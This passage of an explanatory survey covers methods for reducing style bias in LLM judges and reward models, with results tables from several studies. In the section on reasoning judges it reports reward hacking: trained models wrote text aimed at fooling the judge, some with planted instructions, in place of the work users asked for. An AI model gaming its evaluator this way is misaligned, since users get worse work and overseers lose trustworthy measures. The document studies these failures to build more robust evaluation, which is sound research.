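Cai and colleagues tried a lighter version on their image questions, adding one sentence to the prompt that told the judge to work out its own answer before checking the one it was given. They also tried four other sentences, which told the judge to be conservative about accepting answers, warned it that the explanation might bias it, warned it that the explanation might be persuasive, or asked it to summarise the explanation first. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each judge rejected when the answers came with persuasive explanations. The last row shows the average percentage of right answers rejected.

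| Judge | No explanation | Explanation only | Be conservative | Answer first | Bias warning | Persuasion warning | Summarise first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6 | 30.8 | 32.5 | 37.4 | 33.6 | 35.0 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.1 | 33.8 | 35.9 | 33.6 | 37.6 | 33.6 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.7 | 13.4 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 13.4 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 33.3 | 26.0 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 26.8 | 25.6 | 23.0 |
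| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.4 | 12.2 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6 | 15.7 | 15.4 | 18.1 | 14.8 | 25.3 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8 | 20.6 | 22.4 | 23.6 | 23.0 | 19.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 55.4 | 36.6 | 58.2 | 47.2 | 35.2 | 33.1 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 46.9 | 25.8 | 48.5 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 26.0 | 15.8 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 40.6 | 28.7 | 34.3 | 30.8 | 29.9 | 27.7 | 19.9 |
| Average, wrong answers | 40.2 | 24.4 | 30.4 | 27.5 | 25.3 | 25.2 | 24.2 |
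| Average, right answers | 22.5 | 11.3 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 11.8 |

Cai and colleagues report that, in relative terms, the conservative instruction raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% and answering first raised it by 13%. These gains are 6.0 and 3.1 percentage points, both smaller than the 15.8-point drop the explanations had caused.

The two instructions also made judges reject more right answers. On average, the judges became a little stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If we calculate d′ from the average rates, it is 0.52 with the explanation only, 0.55 with the conservative instruction and 0.51 with answering first. Almost three quarters of the gain from the conservative instruction came from Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B, which both also rejected about 15 percentage points more of the right answers.

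Having a judge answer the question first should help only if the judge can answer it correctly. Gemini 3 Flash, which got the most questions right on its own (73.9%), rejected 6.6 percentage points more of the wrong answers when it answered first, and only 0.2 points more of the right ones. GPT-5.4 mini gained only 1.4 points. It had written all the answers being judged, so it may have repeated its mistakes and accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

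The test may also understate what the method can do. The judges ran with little built-in reasoning and normally returned only a label, so some may never have worked out an answer. A fairer test would have the judge solve the problem in a separate call that leaves out the explanation. Cai and colleagues left Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna out of these tests.

Asking the judge for a summary had the least predictable effect. It nearly doubled the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-VL-8B rejected, but lowered Gemma 3-12B's share by ten points. Anyone using such an instruction therefore needs to test it on their own judge.

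### Checking one claim at a time

A biography or a news summary has no single right answer, but a judge can still check much of it. A model splits the text into statements that are each true or false, finds a source for each, and decides whether the source supports it. "Watson and Crick proposed the double helix in 1953" contains one statement about who proposed it and another about when. If the judge sees the statement about the date on its own, the fluency of the surrounding paragraph can't make it more believable.

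Models seem better at checking claims in isolation. In the workplace chats described earlier, they nearly always spotted an impossible statistic when they reviewed that claim alone, but still relied on it in the full conversation.

Mittal and Arike's results on maths solutions show a drawback of this approach. In one test, the judges saw a single step and the steps before it, and decided whether that step followed from the earlier ones. In another, they looked for an error in the whole solution.

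| Judge | Altered steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Correct whole solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 40.4% |

False alarms are much rarer per step than per solution, but they add up over a solution's many steps (a median of 13 here). If o4-mini checked 13 steps and its false alarms were independent, it would flag at least one step in 1 − 0.896¹³ = 76% of correct solutions, compared with 40.4% when it read the solution as a whole. A system that rejects a text after one failed check therefore needs a second, more careful check of whatever the first one flags.

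A writer can also inflate the score. Suppose sources support six of a text's eight claims, or 75%. Adding eight true but trivial claims raises this to 14 out of 16, or 87.5%. The judge can avoid this by counting only claims that bear on the question, but then it has to decide which ones do, and style may influence that decision. The model that splits the text into claims can also drop a hedge, as a rewriter can, and the judge then checks a stronger claim than the author made.

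This method suits summaries, reference articles, and medical or legal answers that should be based on sources. It doesn't detect missing information unless someone lists what the text should contain, and it can't show whether an interpretation is insightful.

### Running code, calculators and proof checkers

Running a program on test inputs shows whether its output is right, regardless of its comments and variable names. The comment "correct code" made GPT-4o more lenient, but it couldn't have changed the result of a test. GPT-5 favored its own code when it had to predict whether code would pass tests, and running the tests would have removed that bias.

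However, tests only cover the cases that someone thought of. If the judge writes the tests itself, a confident description of the program could lead it to test too little. Tests also don't measure how easily other programmers can maintain the code, so a neat layout can still sway a judge that scores readability.

A calculator would have prevented GPT-4's mistake in adding up the book prices. But the judge still has to work out what to calculate, and a confident answer that sets up the wrong calculation may mislead it about this.

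A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so eloquence has no effect on it. But somebody has to write the proof in a formal language and make sure the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the text. The checker also doesn't test whether the theorem is interesting.

Research proposals are harder to check because they describe work that nobody has done yet. A search can find an earlier paper with the same idea, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the idea is new. The judge also has to recognise the same idea in different words, and a proposal in grand language may look more original than it is. When the judge grades literary quality, no tool can replace its own reading, and style is part of what it should grade.

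When tools can check only some of a task's criteria, the judge can score the rest separately, so that a program that fails its tests can't win because it is well presented.

### Training on matched pairs

Developers can also train a judge on pairs that show which differences matter. These made-up examples illustrate three kinds:

| Pair | Question | Answer A | Answer B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
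| Substance | Why does ice float? | Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water. | Water shrinks as it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water. | A is better |
| Style | Why does ice float? | Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water. | **Key point:** water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water! | Tie |
| Off-topic | What is the capital of Peru? | Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water. | Water shrinks as it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water. | Tie |

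A judge needs both labels, since training only on ties would reward it for giving all answers the same score.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained reward models mainly on ordinary preference data, substance pairs and off-topic pairs. To make substance pairs, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse, changing as little else as possible. Off-topic pairs need no rewriting, and developers don't have to know in advance which style features the reward model favours.

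Let g be the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, and σ the logistic function from the previous section. Training tries to minimise these two losses:

loss when A is better = −ln σ(g)

loss for a tie = −½[ln σ(g) + ln σ(−g)]

With a gap of zero between the two scores, the loss is 0.69 for both substance pairs and ties. With a gap of 2, the loss falls to 0.13 for substance pairs and rises to 1.13 for ties. Training therefore pushes the scores apart on substance pairs and together on ties.

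Srivastava and colleagues started from Gemma-2-9B and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the pairs. They tested the trained model on a version of RewardBench with changes that should preserve the meaning, such as paraphrases, odd punctuation and irrelevant comments. The extra pairs raised accuracy on this version from 59.97% to 72.71%. Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 81.22% to 87.84%, so the model still does worse when the wording changes. Accuracy on held-out questions from the training dataset fell slightly, from 74.55% to 74.02%. This may not be a real loss, since those labels may reward style.

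Every version trained with ties was more robust than the one trained on substance pairs alone. Paraphrases were one source of ties, but Srivastava and colleagues point out that a paraphrase may accidentally change the content. Off-topic pairs avoid that problem, but a model could learn from them only to score irrelevant answers equally, and still reward style in relevant ones.

Most of the extra work comes before training, because each original pair needs several calls to a language model. A cheaper model can write the pairs and still give a good part of the benefit. With the open model Gemma-3-27B, accuracy on the altered questions was 67.90%. Once training is done, scoring an answer takes no more computation than with an ordinary reward model.

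Srivastava and colleagues also tested their model under the kind of selection described earlier, by having it pick the best of several answers. With 32 answers to choose from, GPT-4 preferred their model's pick 44.8% of the time and the ordinary reward model's pick 21.9% of the time, with ties in the rest. GPT-4 has style preferences of its own, so a test on harmful requests is more informative. In that test, choosing from 32 replies instead of two raised the success rate of attacks from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary model, and by less, from 32.2% to 39.4%, with the new one.

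*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that answer questions. It rewards a model for holding its position under social pressure, and also for changing it when the evidence changes, so that stubbornness alone isn't rewarded. A vague answer that took no position could still satisfy both aims. A third reward, for stating what the new evidence supports, closes this loophole.

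### Separating style inside a reward model

Some methods try to separate style from substance in the model's internal representation of an answer, the list of numbers it uses to calculate a score. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, a system that converts this representation into two parts and calculates the score from only the first. The second part is meant to hold irrelevant features such as length.

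Three further rules are meant to put the right information in each part. The system must be able to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together, so that nothing important is lost. A penalty keeps the first part as small as possible. A second predictor guesses people's preferences from the second part, and training changes that part until the predictor fails.

Yang and colleagues report higher accuracy in maths and dialogue, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. But the last rule moves anything that predicts preferences out of the second part, including length if the labellers liked long answers. The penalty on the first part may remove such a feature when it predicts preferences only weakly, but it protects much less against a strong bias that the labellers share. Matched pairs don't have this limit, because whoever writes them decides what counts as substance.

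*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tests its reward model by comparing a rewritten answer with a shortened version that has the same content. It reports that the difference in length doesn't affect the model's scores, which respond more to whether an answer is on topic.

Changing a reward model's internal representation takes less compute than retraining it. *SteerRM* uses its pairs of markdown and plain answers to find the internal features that respond to markup, then suppresses them during scoring. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects a model without retraining it, for five biases that include length, bold type and exclamation marks. Both methods require someone to identify the bias first. *One Bias After Another* warns that a simple correction of this sort can't remove a reward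 model's preference for the style of particular language models, because that style is entangled with content and depends on the prompt.

### Judges trained to reason

A judge that reasons before scoring has more chance to check an answer, and developers can train it to do so. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared such judges with ones that give a score immediately. They treated gpt-oss-120b's scores, from 0 to 9, as correct and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce them. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. They then practised scoring, with a reward of

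1 − (predicted score − correct score)² / 81

so a judge that was 3 points out received 0.89.

An 8-billion-parameter judge agreed more closely with gpt-oss-120b when it reasoned for longer. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, it reached 79.9 with about 43 tokens of reasoning, 86.0 with 200 and 89.3 with 982. A judge almost twice its size that didn't reason reached 87.8, so the advantage of reasoning looks small on a fixed set of answers.

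The difference was much larger when Liu and colleagues used the judges to train other models. Models trained by judges that didn't reason eventually got nearly top marks from those judges, while gpt-oss-120b's ratings of them fell. Using larger judges only delayed this, and detailed grading criteria didn't prevent it either. gpt-oss-120b's ratings of models trained by the reasoning judges kept rising.

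Unfortunately, the trained models had learned to fool the judge too. A small Llama model trained this way scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Gemini 2.5, a far stronger model, scored 85.2%. When Liu and colleagues read the Llama model's outputs, they found text designed to win over the judge instead of the work the user had asked for. Warning gpt-oss-120b about the trick in its prompt didn't help. A version trained by a pairwise judge scored 90.8% even with the benchmark's style adjustment turned on. Some outputs included planted instructions, so this isn't purely a style effect. Both deceived judges date from 2025.

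A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set did not predict how well the models it trained would do. One reasoning judge, which had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, had an agreement score of 85.9, and the models it trained did well when gpt-oss-120b graded them. Another, which had learned only from practice at scoring, had an agreement score of 86.0, but the models it trained did badly.

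Reasoning judges also take a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each model and another 32 to run its judge, for about 120 hours. Pairwise judging took about six times as long as scoring answers separately.

### Cost, coverage and adaptation

| Method | Main cost | Suitable tasks | Evidence against someone adapting to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Somebody must know the answer | Questions with one right answer | EMBER used fixed wording |
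| Answering first | One extra solution per question | Problems the judge can solve | Cai and colleagues used fixed explanations |
| Checking claims | A search and a check per claim | Texts that make factual claims | Mittal and Arike used fixed errors |
| Running tools | Writing tests or formal statements | Code, calculations, formal proofs | Style can't change the result, but a writer can aim at known tests |
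| Matched pairs | Several model calls per training pair | Any task where people can agree on what counts as substance | Srivastava and colleagues picked the best of up to 32 answers |
| CausalRM | Training a more complex reward model | Tasks with preference data | Yang and colleagues trained models against it |
| Training to reason | Long reasoning for every verdict | Open-ended tasks | Liu and colleagues trained models that fooled it |

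Picking the best of 32 answers is a much weaker test of a judge than training a model against it for hundreds of steps. The gains from different methods therefore aren't comparable, even when two papers use the same benchmark.

Lamparth and colleagues explain why a fixed test set can't show that a correction for bias will keep working during training. If a developer measures how strongly a reward model favours length on a set of answers and subtracts exactly that much, the corrected model will pass a test for length bias on that set by construction. But a language model trained with it will soon write answers unlike those in the set. On these new answers, the correction may be wrong, or another feature, such as confident wording, may raise the score more. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a real success, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce the same results on the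 original set, even for a tester who knows the true quality of every answer in it. Correcting several biases at once doesn't solve the problem if the developer still tests only on that set.

Lamparth and colleagues classified 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found that none came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed the bias rather than shifted it elsewhere. They recommend testing a correction on at least two language models, using the corrected reward either to pick the best of many answers or to train the model. They say developers should then report how length, confidence and sycophancy changed, and whether the answers were correct.
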